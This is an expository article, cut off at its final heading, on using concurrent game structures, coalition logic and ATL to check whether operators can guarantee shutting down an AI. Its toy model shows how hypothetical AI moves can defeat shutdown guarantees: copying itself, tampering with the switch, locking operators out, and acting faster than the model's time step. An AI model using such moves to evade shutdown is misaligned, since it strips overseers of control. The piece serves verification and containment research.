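# How to model an AI's open-ended actions in concurrent game structures

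## Concurrent game structures and claims about what people can enforce

A concurrent game structure is a mathematical model of a situation in which several agents act at once. It lists the possible states, the moves each agent has in each state, and the state that follows each combination of moves. Computer scientists use such models to check ability claims, which are statements that a group of agents can choose moves that bring about a result whatever the other agents do. "The operators can switch the AI off, whatever the AI does" is an ability claim, and a program can check it quickly against a small model. Building the right model is harder, because an AI system that writes code, sends messages and runs other programs doesn't have a short list of moves that an engineer can write down, as a railway gate does. The modeler has to decide what to use instead of that list.

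Concurrent game structures come from software verification. Engineers there had long used Kripke structures, which consist of states and arrows between them, to model closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. With a Kripke structure, an engineer can check whether every run of the system meets a requirement, or whether some run does. For a component that works alongside others it does not control, the engineer instead wants to know whether it can choose its actions so that the requirement holds whatever the others do. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) developed concurrent game structures and an accompanying logic for such questions.

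### The parts of the model

A concurrent game structure consists of:

- a number k of agents (Alur and colleagues call them players);
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set Π of propositions, the basic facts that can hold or fail in a state, with a labelling function π that gives the set π(q) of propositions true at each state q;
- for each agent a and state q, a number d_a(q) of moves, at least 1, where the moves themselves are just the numbers from 1 to d_a(q);
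- a transition function δ, which takes a state q and one move for every agent and returns the next state, δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ).

A coalition is any set of agents acting together, and a joint move of a coalition contains one move for each member.

In a concurrent game structure, all agents choose their moves at the same time, and these choices together determine the next state. *Using Multiple Models of Reality* (Jamroga 2004) introduces uncertainty by adding an agent, "nature", that makes the undecided choices. Every agent must have at least one move in every state, so an agent that can do nothing needs a move that changes nothing. Moves are only numbers, so the model distinguishes them only by their effect on the next state. An AI's request for more memory and its attempt to flatter the operator are interchangeable if they lead to the same next state whatever the other agents choose.

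This deliberately small model has two agents, a group of operators (H) and an AI (A). The operators act as a single agent. A state is a pair (m, x), where m is 1 if the AI runs on its main machine, x is 1 if a copy of the AI runs somewhere else, and each is 0 otherwise. The four states are therefore 00, 01, 10 and 11. The model needs only one proposition, off, which is true only at 00. H can choose wait, which does nothing, or cut, which sets m to 0. A can choose work or ask, which puts a question to the operators, and neither move changes m or x. Each agent has both of its moves in every state, even where a move has no effect. Play starts at 10, with the AI on its main machine and nowhere else.

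### One step: coalition logic

In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) addresses a gap in the simplest way of modelling several agents, which draws a separate set of arrows between states for each agent. An arrow for agent 1 from s to t means that agent 1 can bring about t from s. If agent 2 has an arrow from s to u, the model doesn't specify which state follows when both act at once. Pauly instead attaches a game to every state, in which all the agents' actions together determine the next state. Jamroga points out that the resulting models differ from concurrent game structures only in notation.

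Coalition logic, the language Pauly defined for these models, has propositions, "not", "or", and an operator [C] for every coalition C. The truth condition for the operator, with H as the coalition, runs as follows:

> [H]φ is true at a state q if and only if H has a joint move such that, for every joint move of the other agents, φ is true at the next state.

*A Logic of Inability* (2026) uses the same condition and describes it as one-step enforceability. No plan over time enters into it.

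To evaluate [H]off at 10, go through H's moves and look at every reply.

| H's move | A's move | Next state | Is off true there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | work | 10 | no |
| wait | ask | 10 | no |
| cut | work | 00 | yes |
| cut | ask | 00 | yes |

At 10, cut leads to 00 whether the AI chooses work or ask. [H]off is therefore true there, since the operators need only one move that guarantees off. [H]¬off is also true at 10, because if the operators choose wait, the AI keeps running whichever reply it makes. So in this model the operators alone decide whether the AI runs. At 11, [H]off is false, because cut leads to 01, where the copy is still running.

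The condition requires H to have a single move that works against every move the AI could make. It is not enough for H to have, for each move of the AI, some move that works against it. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) makes this explicit by treating the evaluation of a single step as a game in turns. One player picks the coalition's moves, and then an opponent who knows those moves picks everyone else's.

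Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, gives the example of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Neither player can enforce a win, because whichever side one shows, the other could show the side that beats it. Similarly, if [H]off is false, the AI may still have no move that keeps it running, because it may be that neither side can settle the matter alone. So [A]¬off needs its own check, except in models where only one agent has a choice in each state, as Alur and colleagues note. If [H]off is true, however, [A]¬off must be false, because otherwise both sides could use their moves at once and the next state would be both off and not off.

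When H contains several people, the group can have abilities that no member has alone. Jamroga gives the example of a variable with the value 0 or 1, a server that accepts or rejects changes to it, and a client that requests a value. When the variable is 0, the client cannot enforce 1, because the server may reject the request. The server cannot enforce 1 either, because the client may request 0, but the two can enforce it together. A shutdown procedure that needs two keys works the same way, since [H]off is true when H is the pair of key-holders and false when H is either one alone.

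Knowing everything that can happen in a system is not enough to determine who can enforce what. Alur and colleagues compare two models of a system in which a process controls a variable x and the environment controls a variable y. In the first model, the environment sets y independently of what the process does to x in the same step. In the second, the environment also has moves that depend on the new value of x, such as setting y to that value. Both models allow the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal at all times. A model therefore has to include each agent's moves and the effect of each move for every choice the other agents could make.

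### Many steps: alternating-time temporal logic

Switching a system off may take longer than one step. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is the logic that Alur and colleagues designed for abilities over time. Its formulas have the form ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ, meaning that H has a strategy that makes ψ true over time, and ψ can be one of these conditions:

- Xφ: φ is true in the next state;
- Gφ: φ is true now and in every later state;
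- φ₁ U φ₂: φ₂ is true at some point, and φ₁ is true at every point before it.

"Eventually φ", or Fφ, is the special case of U in which φ₁ is a formula that is always true.

A strategy for an agent is a function that takes any finite history of states and returns a move available to the agent in the last state. If each member of H follows a fixed strategy and the other agents move freely, the infinite runs that can occur from q are the outcomes of those strategies. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ is true at q if and only if the members of H have strategies whose outcomes from q all satisfy ψ. The single-step formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Xφ has the same truth condition as [H]φ, so coalition logic is a fragment of ATL.

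Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a train and a gate controller. The train may request entry. The controller can then grant, deny or delay the request, and a train with a grant may enter or give the grant up. Whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller has a strategy that keeps it outside forever. Neither player alone has a strategy that gets the train in, because the train can always stay away and the controller can keep denying requests, but together they have one.

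Strategies may use the whole history, but for ATL formulas on finite structures, if H has any strategy that works, it has one that depends only on the current state. A plan for the operators can therefore be a table with one move per state, provided they can see which state they are in. Alur and colleagues also considered agents with partial information about the state, and found that checking ATL formulas is then undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Operators who cannot tell 10 from 11 have only partial information, but the ordinary semantics treats them as if they knew the exact state.

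### Working backwards from the goal

Model checking means finding the states of a model where a given formula is true. For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ, which means "H can eventually reach φ", the standard method starts from the states where φ is true.

1. Let R be the set of states where φ is true.
2. Find every state from which H has a joint move that leads into R against all replies, and add these states to R.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

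Alur and colleagues write Pre(H, R) for the states found in step 2. They are the states that pass the [H] test with "the next state is in R" in place of φ. After i rounds, R contains exactly the states from which H can guarantee φ within i steps.

When the loop stops, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ is true at the states in R and false at all others. The loop adds a state to R when H has a joint move there that leads only to states added earlier, so by repeatedly playing such moves H reaches a state where φ is true. At a state outside R, the other agents can answer every joint move of H with a reply that keeps play outside R, so they can keep play from ever reaching a state where φ is true.

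For the train and the controller together, the loop starts from the state where the train is in the gate. The first round adds the state where the train has a grant, the second adds the state where it has made a request, and the third adds the state where it is outside and has not made a request. For the train alone, the first round adds the same state, but the second adds nothing because the controller may deny the request, so the loop stops.

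For the operators and the AI, R starts as {00}. Round one adds 10, where cut leads to 00 whichever reply the AI makes. It does not add 01 or 11, because cut leaves the copy running. Round two adds nothing. So ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true at 00 and 10 and false at 01 and 11.

That result covers operators who start trying to switch the AI off at once. Usually they also want to be able to let it work for as long as they like and still switch it off later. ATL can express this as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, where ∅ is the empty coalition. An empty coalition has no moves to choose, so whatever follows it must hold on every possible run. To check a formula with G, the loop shrinks a set instead of growing one. It starts with the states where the inner formula is true, here {00, 10}, and removes any state from which the coalition cannot keep play inside the set. No joint move in the model sets x to 1, so the loop removes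 nothing, and the stronger claim is true at 10 too.

The method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. The operators' model has 16 transitions, four joint moves in each of four states. But models get big quickly, because a system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states and each additional agent multiplies the number of joint moves. Jamroga describes a toy planning problem about a rocket that is in London or Paris, with its tank full or empty and its cargo in or out. The model of this problem has only 8 states but 300 transitions.

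### What "whatever the others do" covers

The phrase "for every joint move of the other agents" covers only the AI's moves numbered 1 to d_A(q), not everything the AI might do. In state 10 these moves are work and ask, so the proof that the operators can switch the AI off consists of two lookups, one for cut against work and one for cut against ask.

The check ignores how likely the AI is to choose a listed move and whether it would have any reason to, so a single bad reply on the list is enough to defeat a move of H. Jamroga describes models of this type as assuming the worst possible response from the rest of the world, which gives a lower bound on an agent's abilities. The bound can fail if the real AI has a move that the list omits, because the check never considers that move.

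The idea of ability doesn't require the list of moves to be short, or even finite. Alur and colleagues define the structures with finitely many states and finitely many moves in each, but the truth condition for [H]φ uses neither requirement. It needs a set of moves to range over, and Pauly allows any nonempty set. Goranko and colleagues likewise put no limit on the number of states or actions, and Jamroga calls the finiteness requirement inessential and easy to drop. The algorithm, however, does depend on finiteness. Step 2 tries the joint moves one by one, and the loop is certain to stop only because every round except the last adds a state, and a finite model has finitely many to add. If an AI can send infinitely many different messages, what people can enforce against it is still well defined, but the unmodified algorithm may never compute it.

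## What an unlisted move does to a guarantee

The proof that the operators can switch the AI off from state 10 uses one human move, cut, and checks it against two AI moves, work and ask. Suppose the real AI can also copy itself to another machine. This extra move, copy, sets x to 1 wherever the AI is running and does nothing at 00. With copy in the model, the next states from 10 are:

| H's move at 10 | A plays work | A plays ask | A plays copy |
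|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| cut | 00 | 00 | 01 |

If the operators cut the main machine in the same step in which the AI copies itself, play goes to 01, where the main machine is off and the copy is running. So cut no longer guarantees off, and wait never did, which makes [H]off false at 10. More time doesn't help, because the backward loop that starts from {00} now adds no state, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true only at 00. The AI has also gained an ability, because copy keeps it running whether the operators wait or cut, so [A]¬off is true at 10.

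The old proof contained no mistake. It was a correct proof about an AI with two moves.

### Which way a claim can change

Extra AI moves can destroy a guarantee of this kind but cannot create one. To state this exactly, take a concurrent game structure M and add moves for A in some of its states. The larger structure M⁺ keeps the states, the propositions, the other agents' moves, and the next state for every combination of moves that M already had. Let φ be non-strategic, meaning that it contains only propositions, "not" and "or", with no ability operators. Then:

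> If [H]φ is true at a state q in M⁺, it is true at q in M.

The proof takes three steps.

1. If [H]φ is true at q in M⁺, H has a joint move h there that leads to a state where φ is true, whatever the other agents play in M⁺.
2. Every reply the others have in M is also a reply in M⁺, and it leads to the same next state.
3. The truth of φ at a state depends only on the propositions true there, which are the same in both structures. So h guarantees φ in M as well.

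Adding any number of moves for the AI therefore cannot make [H]φ true if it was false in M, but it can make [H]φ false if it was true, as copy shows.

The condition that φ is non-strategic matters, as [H]¬[H]off shows. This formula means that the operators can bring about a state from which they cannot enforce off in one step. In the original model it is false at 10, because wait leads to 10, cut leads to 00, and [H]off is true at both. Adding copy makes it true, because wait then leads to 10 or 11, and [H]off is false at both. The part ¬[H]off means that the operators lack an ability, and extra AI moves can take that ability away. If no [H] appears inside a negation, a formula that is true in M⁺ is also true in M. The same holds for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ when ψ is a condition on non-strategic facts, because any run that the AI can produce in M against a given human strategy is also possible in M⁺.

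For other claims, the direction of the effect depends on whether the agent with the new move belongs to the coalition. The move gives the coalition another option if the agent is a member, but otherwise it is another reply the coalition has to withstand.

| Claim, with φ non-strategic | Extra moves for the AI | Extra moves for the operators |
|---|---|---|
| [H]φ: the operators can enforce φ | can only become false | can only become true |
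| [A]φ: the AI can enforce φ | can only become true | can only become false |
| ¬[A]φ: the AI cannot enforce φ | can only become false | can only become true |
| [{H, A}]φ: the operators and the AI can enforce φ together | can only become true | can only become true |
| [∅]φ: φ comes true whatever anyone does | can only become false | can only become false |

An engineer with an incomplete list of AI moves can therefore trust a negative result more than a positive one. If the check finds [H]off false, the real operators lack that ability too, as long as the model includes all their moves and its existing entries are right. If the check finds [H]off true, an unlisted AI move could still make it false. Leaving out a human move can't make [H]φ wrongly true, since the real operators can do at least what the model allows, but listing a move they don't have can. When two models differ in their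 states as well as their moves, engineers can compare them by alternating simulation, a relation under which whatever a chosen coalition can enforce in one model it can also enforce in the other.

None of this applies to corrections of existing transitions. If an engineer learns that playing cut against ask leads to a state other than 00, the claims can change from true to false or from false to true.

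### How many new moves break the guarantee

The move copy might be an unusually damaging example, but this model is small enough to check by counting the possible moves. The effect of a new AI move at 10 consists of two entries, the next state if the operators wait and the next state if they cut. Each entry can be any of the four states, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible moves.

The operators cannot guarantee shutdown by choosing wait, because the AI can keep running by choosing work. So [H]off survives only if the new move's entry for cut is 00. This holds for 4 of the 16 moves, and the other 12 destroy the guarantee. In 9 of those 12, the entry for wait isn't 00 either, so the AI gains a move that keeps it running whatever the operators do. In the remaining 3, neither side alone can determine whether the AI keeps running.

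The stronger claim from the previous section, that the operators will always be able to switch the AI off later (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off), breaks more easily. The entry for cut must still be 00, and the entry for wait must be 00 or 10, since the operators can never switch the AI off from 01 or 11. Only 2 of the 16 moves meet both conditions.

Several unlisted moves are more likely to break the guarantee than one, because the same human move has to work against all of them. With two new moves the guarantee survives in 1 case out of 16, and with five in 1 out of 1,024. It would help if the operators had a second way to switch the AI off that also worked against every listed move. A single new move would then have to defeat both ways, which 9 in 16 possible moves do, compared with the 12 in 16 that defeat one way alone.

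These fractions are not probabilities. They weight every pair of entries equally, including bizarre ones such as a move that switches the AI off only if the operators wait. They also depend on how finely the engineer divides up the states. A model that recorded only whether the AI is running would have two states and four possible new moves, two of which would destroy the guarantee. The count does show that copy needed no special property to break the guarantee. The guarantee required one particular entry to be 00, and nothing in the model forces an unknown move to have 00 there.

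### Claims that the AI is unable to do something

Safety requirements often take a negative form: the AI cannot leave its machine, or cannot stop a shutdown. Decisions about training can depend on such claims. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an incident contradicted its safety case. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the containment of models in sandboxes during research.

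In *A Logic of Inability*, Shanxia Wang adds an operator to coalition logic for claims of this kind. A coalition is unable to ensure φ exactly when it cannot enforce φ, so "the AI is unable to do harm" becomes ¬[A]harm. This means that for every move of the AI, the other agents have some reply after which no harm occurs. An unlisted move may have no such reply, so it can make the claim false, just as it can with [H]off. Wang's operator cannot change that, because any formula that contains it translates back into ordinary coalition logic.

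Wang proves laws that help an engineer decide which inability to check. If the AI and a second agent together are unable to ensure something, then the AI alone is unable to ensure it. The converse does not hold, so proving that the AI alone is unable to ensure something does not rule out that it could do so with a cooperative employee or another AI system. Checking harms one at a time can also mislead. Wang gives a model in which an agent has a single move, after which another agent's choice decides whether p or q comes true. The first agent is unable to ensure p and unable to ensure q, but it does ensure "p or q". Likewise, an AI might be unable to ensure either of two harms but still able to ensure that one of them happens.

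Even with a complete list of moves, ¬[A]harm is not a complete safety guarantee because, as Wang notes, harm may still occur under some combinations of moves. In the operators' model, let the proposition copied be true at 01 and 11, where a copy exists. Suppose the AI can copy itself only if the operators wait in that step. Then the AI cannot enforce copied, because the operators could cut, but a copy will exist if the AI tries to copy itself and they wait. A stricter requirement is [∅]¬copied, which means that no combination of moves leads to a copy. Wang shows that this is equivalent to saying that all the agents together cannot bring one about.

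All the claims in the next table are true at 10 in the original model.

| Claim at 10 | New AI moves, out of 16, that make it false |
|---|---|
| ¬[A]copied: the AI cannot force a copy | 4 |
| ¬[A]¬off: the AI cannot force itself to keep running | 9 |
| [H]off: the operators can switch the AI off | 12 |
| [∅]¬copied: no copy appears whatever anyone does | 12 |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off: the operators can always switch the AI off later | 14 |

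The claim that the AI cannot force a copy is the most robust to unlisted moves, but only because it rules out so little. It stays true when we add any move that the operators could have countered, even if they don't.

*Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) identifies a different gap. A contained AI that cannot force a breach may still be able to force that no breach occurs, and it could use that power as leverage. Wang therefore proposes full inability as a criterion for containment, meaning that the AI can enforce neither φ nor ¬φ. This criterion suits questions that people should decide. In the original model, for example, the AI is fully unable with respect to off at 10, since the operators alone determine whether it runs. The criterion suits a breach less well, because it rejects even a sandbox in which no combination of moves can lead to a breach. In such a sandbox every coalition, including the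 AI alone, can trivially enforce that no breach occurs. Because full inability consists of two inability claims, adding an unlisted AI move to the model can make it fail but cannot make it hold.

*A Logic of Inability* states that its operator does not distinguish a real lack of power from an agent's ignorance of its own abilities, unawareness of available actions, a shortage of resources, an institutional ban, or a computation that would take too long. It also states that the operator does not describe an agent that becomes able over time, for example by learning or acquiring resources.

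Unawareness matters most here, whether it is the AI's or the engineer's. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) counts an action as available even if the agents don't know they can perform it, don't want to, or would break the law by doing so. An engineer who lists an AI's moves should do the same, because the AI can later discover a move it doesn't know about now, and a rule against copying does not make copying impossible. The engineer may also be unaware of a move, and the logic has no way to express that. The formula ¬[A]harm comes out true whether the AI has no harmful move or has one that nobody thought of.

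### New routes and new states

What it takes to repair a model depends on what the unlisted move does. It may:

- lead by a new route to a state that the model already has;
- lead to a state that the model lacks;
- take away an option that the operators were supposed to have;
- happen between the model's time steps.

The move "copy" is a new route to known states, so the engineer can repair the model by adding one column to the table of next states. A finite model has only finitely many possible columns, which is why it was possible to count 16 of them. The engineer can also look for moves that nobody has thought of yet by taking each bad entry in a column and asking what would produce it. This is a more limited task than listing everything else the AI can do, which has no obvious end. For example, the AI could still be running elsewhere after the operators cut the main machine if it had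 copied itself or scheduled a program on another machine.

That search can find only states that the model can describe, and the states in the operators' model record where the AI is running but not whether the switch works. Suppose the AI has a move, tamper, that disables the switch. If the operators cut in the same step, the cut takes effect first and play goes to 00. If they wait, play goes to a new state, 10*, where the AI runs on its main machine and cut has no effect.

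The claim [H]off is still true at 10, since cut leads to 00 whether the AI plays work, ask or tamper. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true there too. But ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is now false, because if the operators wait once, they may end up in 10*, where they can never switch the AI off. They can still switch it off now, but they are no longer guaranteed to be able to do so later. An operator who watches only whether the AI is running can't tell 10* from 10, because the same propositions are true at both.

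To repair the model, the engineer must add a variable for the switch and work out what every move does when the switch is broken. The monotonicity result and its proof still hold at the old states, because the old moves still lead to the old states. Some logics represent tampering more directly by letting agents rewrite the transition graph during play. A missing state can also leave out a harm that no proposition in the model describes. If the AI publishes private data and no variable records it, play stays in state 10 and every claim keeps its truth value, so the model gives no guarantee about private data.

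### Moves that take away a human option

Suppose the AI has a move, lock, that shuts the operators out of their console for one step, so they cannot carry out cut. A concurrent game structure cannot represent this literally, because the moves available to H depend only on the state. Every human move available in a state must therefore be possible alongside every AI move.

Li and Ju call this assumption the independence of agents. It means that if two coalitions share no members and each has an available joint action, the two actions are available together. They argue that this is too strong in general. For example, either of two people can sit in a room's only chair or walk through a narrow doorway, but they cannot both do so at once. Whether one person's action is possible depends on what the other does at that moment, which they describe as conditional availability.

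They also question two other assumptions of concurrent game structures. Seriality means that every coalition always has an available joint action, and it fails when a game is over. Determinism means that only one next state is possible once all the agents have chosen, and it fails when two people throw dice and the higher number wins.

Li and Ju's minimal coalition logic drops all three assumptions. A combination of moves may have no next state at all, which means that it cannot happen, or it may have several. A coalition's joint action is available if at least one combination that contains it can happen. The formula [C]φ is true if C has an available joint action such that φ is true at every state that can follow. With lock in the model, the entries at 10 are:

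| H's move at 10 | A plays work | A plays ask | A plays lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| cut | 00 | 00 | cannot happen |

Under these rules, cut is available because it can happen alongside work, and it can only lead to state 00. So [H]off is true at 10, even though the AI can prevent the operators from cutting. [A]¬off is also true at 10, because lock can only happen alongside wait, and the AI is still running afterwards. In an ordinary concurrent game structure, the two claims are never both true.

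Li and Ju designed the minimal logic for actions whose availability depends on what others do, so this is not a defect. But [H]off now means that the operators have a move that switches the AI off if they get to make it, not that they can switch it off whatever the AI does. The monotonicity result also fails here. Suppose the operators can take over the AI's terminal and shut it down, but only if the AI releases the terminal in the same step. If the model omits the AI's release move, the takeover is unavailable. Adding that move makes the takeover available, and [H]off can go from false to true.

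A simple repair for a shutdown guarantee, within ordinary concurrent game structures, is to keep cut among the operators' moves whatever the AI does and give it no effect against lock. The entry "cannot happen" becomes 10. Cut now effectively means "try to cut" and no longer guarantees off, so [H]off is false, as it should be. If the lock lasted longer than one step, the model would need an extra state for it, as it does for tampering.

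Li and Ju consider this reading of actions as attempts and raise two objections. First, it makes availability trivial, because people can always try anything, yet it makes sense to say that two people cannot both sit on one chair. Second, it seems to conflict with determinism, since nothing determines who gets the chair if both try.

The first objection matters if one wants a logic of what people can do in the everyday sense. It matters less for a shutdown, where the operators care whether the AI goes off and a failed attempt rightly counts against the guarantee. The objection about determinism is practical, since a single entry of 10 may be wrong if the engineer doesn't know whether cut or lock wins when both happen at once. The engineer can enter the result that is worse for the operators, or add "nature" as an agent outside H that picks the winner. [H]off is false either way. Li and Ju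 find it strange to suppose that nature does something when a vase thrown from a window breaks. It may be strange as a description of the world, but in the model, adding nature only means that the operators' move has to work for every possible outcome.

A later paper by Li and Ju, *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), treats the three assumptions as separate choices. Keeping or dropping each one gives eight logics, and Li and Ju prove that the axioms of each logic suffice to derive all its valid formulas. They also describe when each assumption is reasonable.

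| Assumption | Corresponding axiom | Reasonable when |
|---|---|---|
| Seriality | [C]⊤, where ⊤ is always true | agents can always do nothing |
| Independence | ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), for C and D with no common member | actions do not interfere, or are only attempts |
| Determinism | [C](φ ∨ ψ) → ([C]φ ∨ [N]ψ), where N contains all agents | nature is one of the agents |

Dropping seriality can lead to a modeling mistake. An engineer might give the AI no moves at 00, since it isn't running. In the minimal logic, no combination of moves could then happen at 00, so the operators would have no available action there either. [H]off would therefore be false at 00, the one state where the AI is already off. Giving the AI an idle move at 00 avoids this.

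### Action between time steps

In each step of a concurrent game structure, every agent makes one move. An operator may take a minute to decide, and a program can do a great deal in that time. Choosing a time step therefore means making an assumption about how fast the AI acts.

Speed can help the AI in two ways, and only one of them threatens [H]off. In the other, the AI sees what the operators have chosen before it acts, which in effect gives it extra moves such as "work if they wait, ask if they cut". If these combine only listed moves, a true [H]φ stays true, because the human move already works against every listed reply. Claims that the AI is unable to force an outcome can still become false. In matching pennies, neither player can force a win when both choose at once, but a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can always win. So a proof of ¬[A]harm may fail for an AI that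 reacts quickly, even if it uses only listed moves.

An AI that acts several times in one step is a problem for both kinds of claim. Suppose that copying takes two actions, prepare and then send, and that the model allows one AI action per step. The operators can then play cut while the AI is preparing, so the game moves to 00 and [H]off is true at 10. If the real AI can prepare and send before the cut takes effect, it has a move at 10 that leads to 01. The model lists both actions separately but doesn't list the sequence as a single move.

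The engineer can shorten the model's time step until the AI acts at most once in it, but then the operators need many steps to make one decision, and the model has to record how far along they are. Or the engineer can keep the long step and list everything a sequence of actions could achieve within it. If the AI chooses among 3 actions 20 times per step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, although in a small model many of them lead to the same next states.

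## Choosing how to represent the AI's moves

An AI may be able to fit many sequences of actions into one step, but at state 10 of the operators' model, they can differ only in which state follows if the operators wait and which follows if they cut. An engineer can therefore describe the AI's moves by naming them or by stating their results. The engineer can also specify which parts of the state the AI controls, or add stand-ins for moves that the engineer suspects but can't describe.

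### Named actions

The operators' model uses named actions, so anyone who doubts an entry in its table can try the two moves together and see what happens. If [H]off is false, the check also identifies, for each human move, the AI move that defeats it. Named actions suit agents with a fixed set of commands, such as a railway gate or operators with a two-button console.

Early agents built on language models were close to this, because they picked from a menu of predefined tools. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) argued that such menus were too narrow and that an agent could not combine several tools in one action. It proposed CodeAct, in which the agent writes Python code that an interpreter runs, so the agent can use any available software package. Acting through code is now common. The coding agents described in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026)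 search a codebase, edit files, run tests and propose changes inside an isolated environment.

Such an agent has as many moves as there are programs it can write. A file of 1,000 bytes can have 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Even if only a tiny share of these are working programs, there are too many to give each its own column in a table. In the operators' model, each of these programs has one of only 16 possible columns at state 10. But to find the right column, the engineer has to know what the program does, which requires a description of what each command in it does.

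*MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that description. For each type of program, people wrote a small logical foundation, and AI agents extended it with descriptions of what library functions do. The researchers checked a random fifth of the descriptions by hand and tested each library on three safe and three unsafe programs. They then froze the descriptions, and other agents translated each program into Dafny, a language with automatic proof checking, and repaired it until a safety proof succeeded. This worked for all 100 short terminal programs, but only 82 passed a separate set of security tests. Most of the 18 failures were in programs that involved privileged access or several processes at once, where the descriptions left out some effects that mattered for security. All 100 programs for graphics processors and all 20 for a robot arm passed both the proof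 check and the separate tests, because the descriptions there already covered what the tests measured.

An infinite list of moves can leave out as much as a short one. The truth condition for [H]φ allows infinitely many moves, so an engineer might try to avoid omissions by making every program a move. But suppose the AI's moves at 10 are "ask question 1", "ask question 2" and so on for every whole number. Each of these moves has the same column as ask, so [H]off is true, and copying is still missing.

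If the AI's moves are all the programs it could run, the engineer still needs a rule that gives the next state for each combination of program and human move. A rule that covers files but ignores the network gives the wrong next state for a program that copies the AI to another machine, so the model still misses the copying even though the program is on the list of moves. The list also omits anything the AI can do without running a program, such as talking an operator out of using the switch.

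### Effects

An effectivity function describes what each coalition can force, without naming moves. Each state of the model has its own effectivity function E, which gives each coalition C a family E(C) of sets of states. A set X belongs to E(C) if C can force the next state to be in X. [H]φ is true at a state exactly when the set of all states where φ is true belongs to E(H) there.

A coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set, so for a finite model it is enough to list the smallest ones. At state 10 they are:

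| Coalition | AI has work and ask | AI also has copy |
|---|---|---|
| the operators | {00}, {10} | {00, 01}, {10, 11} |
| the AI | {00, 10} | {00, 10}, {01, 11} |
| both together | {00}, {10} | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} |
| nobody (∅) | {00, 10} | {00, 01, 10, 11} |

The operators can force {00} only when copy is unavailable, so [H]off is true in the original model and false in the enlarged one. Work and ask no longer appear separately in the table because both leave exactly 00 and 10 possible. Adding more programs with that effect would not change the table.

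An engineer who writes such a table directly, without starting from moves, could write down powers that no game can produce. Pauly gave five conditions for ruling this out and called functions that meet them playable. With S as the set of all states and N as the set of all agents, they are:

- **Outcome monotonicity:** if C can force X, C can force every set that contains X.
- **Safety:** every coalition can force S.
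- **Liveness:** no coalition can force the empty set.
- **Superadditivity:** if C can force X, D can force Y, and C and D have no common member, then C and D together can force X ∩ Y, the states in both sets.
- **N-maximality:** if the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X, then N can force X.

Superadditivity and liveness together imply that [H]off and [A]¬off can't both be true. So if one team reports that the operators can force {00} and another reports that the AI can force {01, 10, 11}, either one report is wrong or the teams were describing different situations.

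Pauly's theorem stated that a function is playable if and only if some game gives every coalition exactly the powers the function assigns to it. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions*, showed that this can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one agent and the natural numbers as outcomes. The agent can force exactly the infinite sets, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers.

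All five conditions hold. Superadditivity, for instance, holds because an infinite set stays infinite after losing finitely many numbers. Yet no game has these powers. The empty coalition can force the set of all numbers except 7, because that set leaves out only one number, so 7 never occurs, whatever a does. The same argument rules out every other number, but a game must have some outcome.

In a real game, the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that contain every possible outcome, and the smallest of these is the set of possible outcomes itself. The counterexample has no smallest set, because removing a number from any set that the empty coalition can force leaves another set that it can force. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini call a playable function truly playable if there is a smallest set that the empty coalition can force, and they prove that exactly these functions come from games.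 An equivalent condition is that whenever all the agents together can force X, they can force some single state in X. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) gives another proof of the corrected theorem.

With finitely many states, every playable function is truly playable, so the correction doesn't affect the operators' model, but it could affect a model whose states record files of unlimited length. In one example from Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, each of two agents can rule out only finitely many configurations of their environment, and even together they cannot narrow the next configuration down to a finite set. No game between those two agents alone gives them these powers. Adding a player who, like nature, picks the outcome from whatever the others leave open fixes this and preserves the powers of every nonempty coalition of the original agents.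 Coalition logic has the same valid formulas with either kind of function, so its axioms didn't need to change. The difference matters when turning a table of powers back into a game with moves.

An effectivity function contains everything needed to evaluate [C]φ, but it doesn't show what a move leaves for others to decide. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, give the example of two robots at a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b. In a second version delegation is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates. Both versions have the same effectivity function, because in each one robot a can force "open", "closed" and, by monotonicity, "open or closed". But only the working version includes a move by a that leaves both outcomes possible.

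Chen and colleagues define an actual power as the exact set of outcomes that a move leaves possible. To check whether an AI can leave a decision to its operators, an engineer needs either actual powers or the named moves themselves. For two agents, they prove which conditions determine whether a family of actual powers comes from a game. Those conditions are not sufficient for three agents, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that adds nature to the operators and the AI.

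Representing the AI's moves as effects works well when an engineer can argue about what the AI could bring about but not about how. If someone later has to trace a failure to a particular action, effects are a poor choice because the table doesn't contain actions.

### Controlled variables

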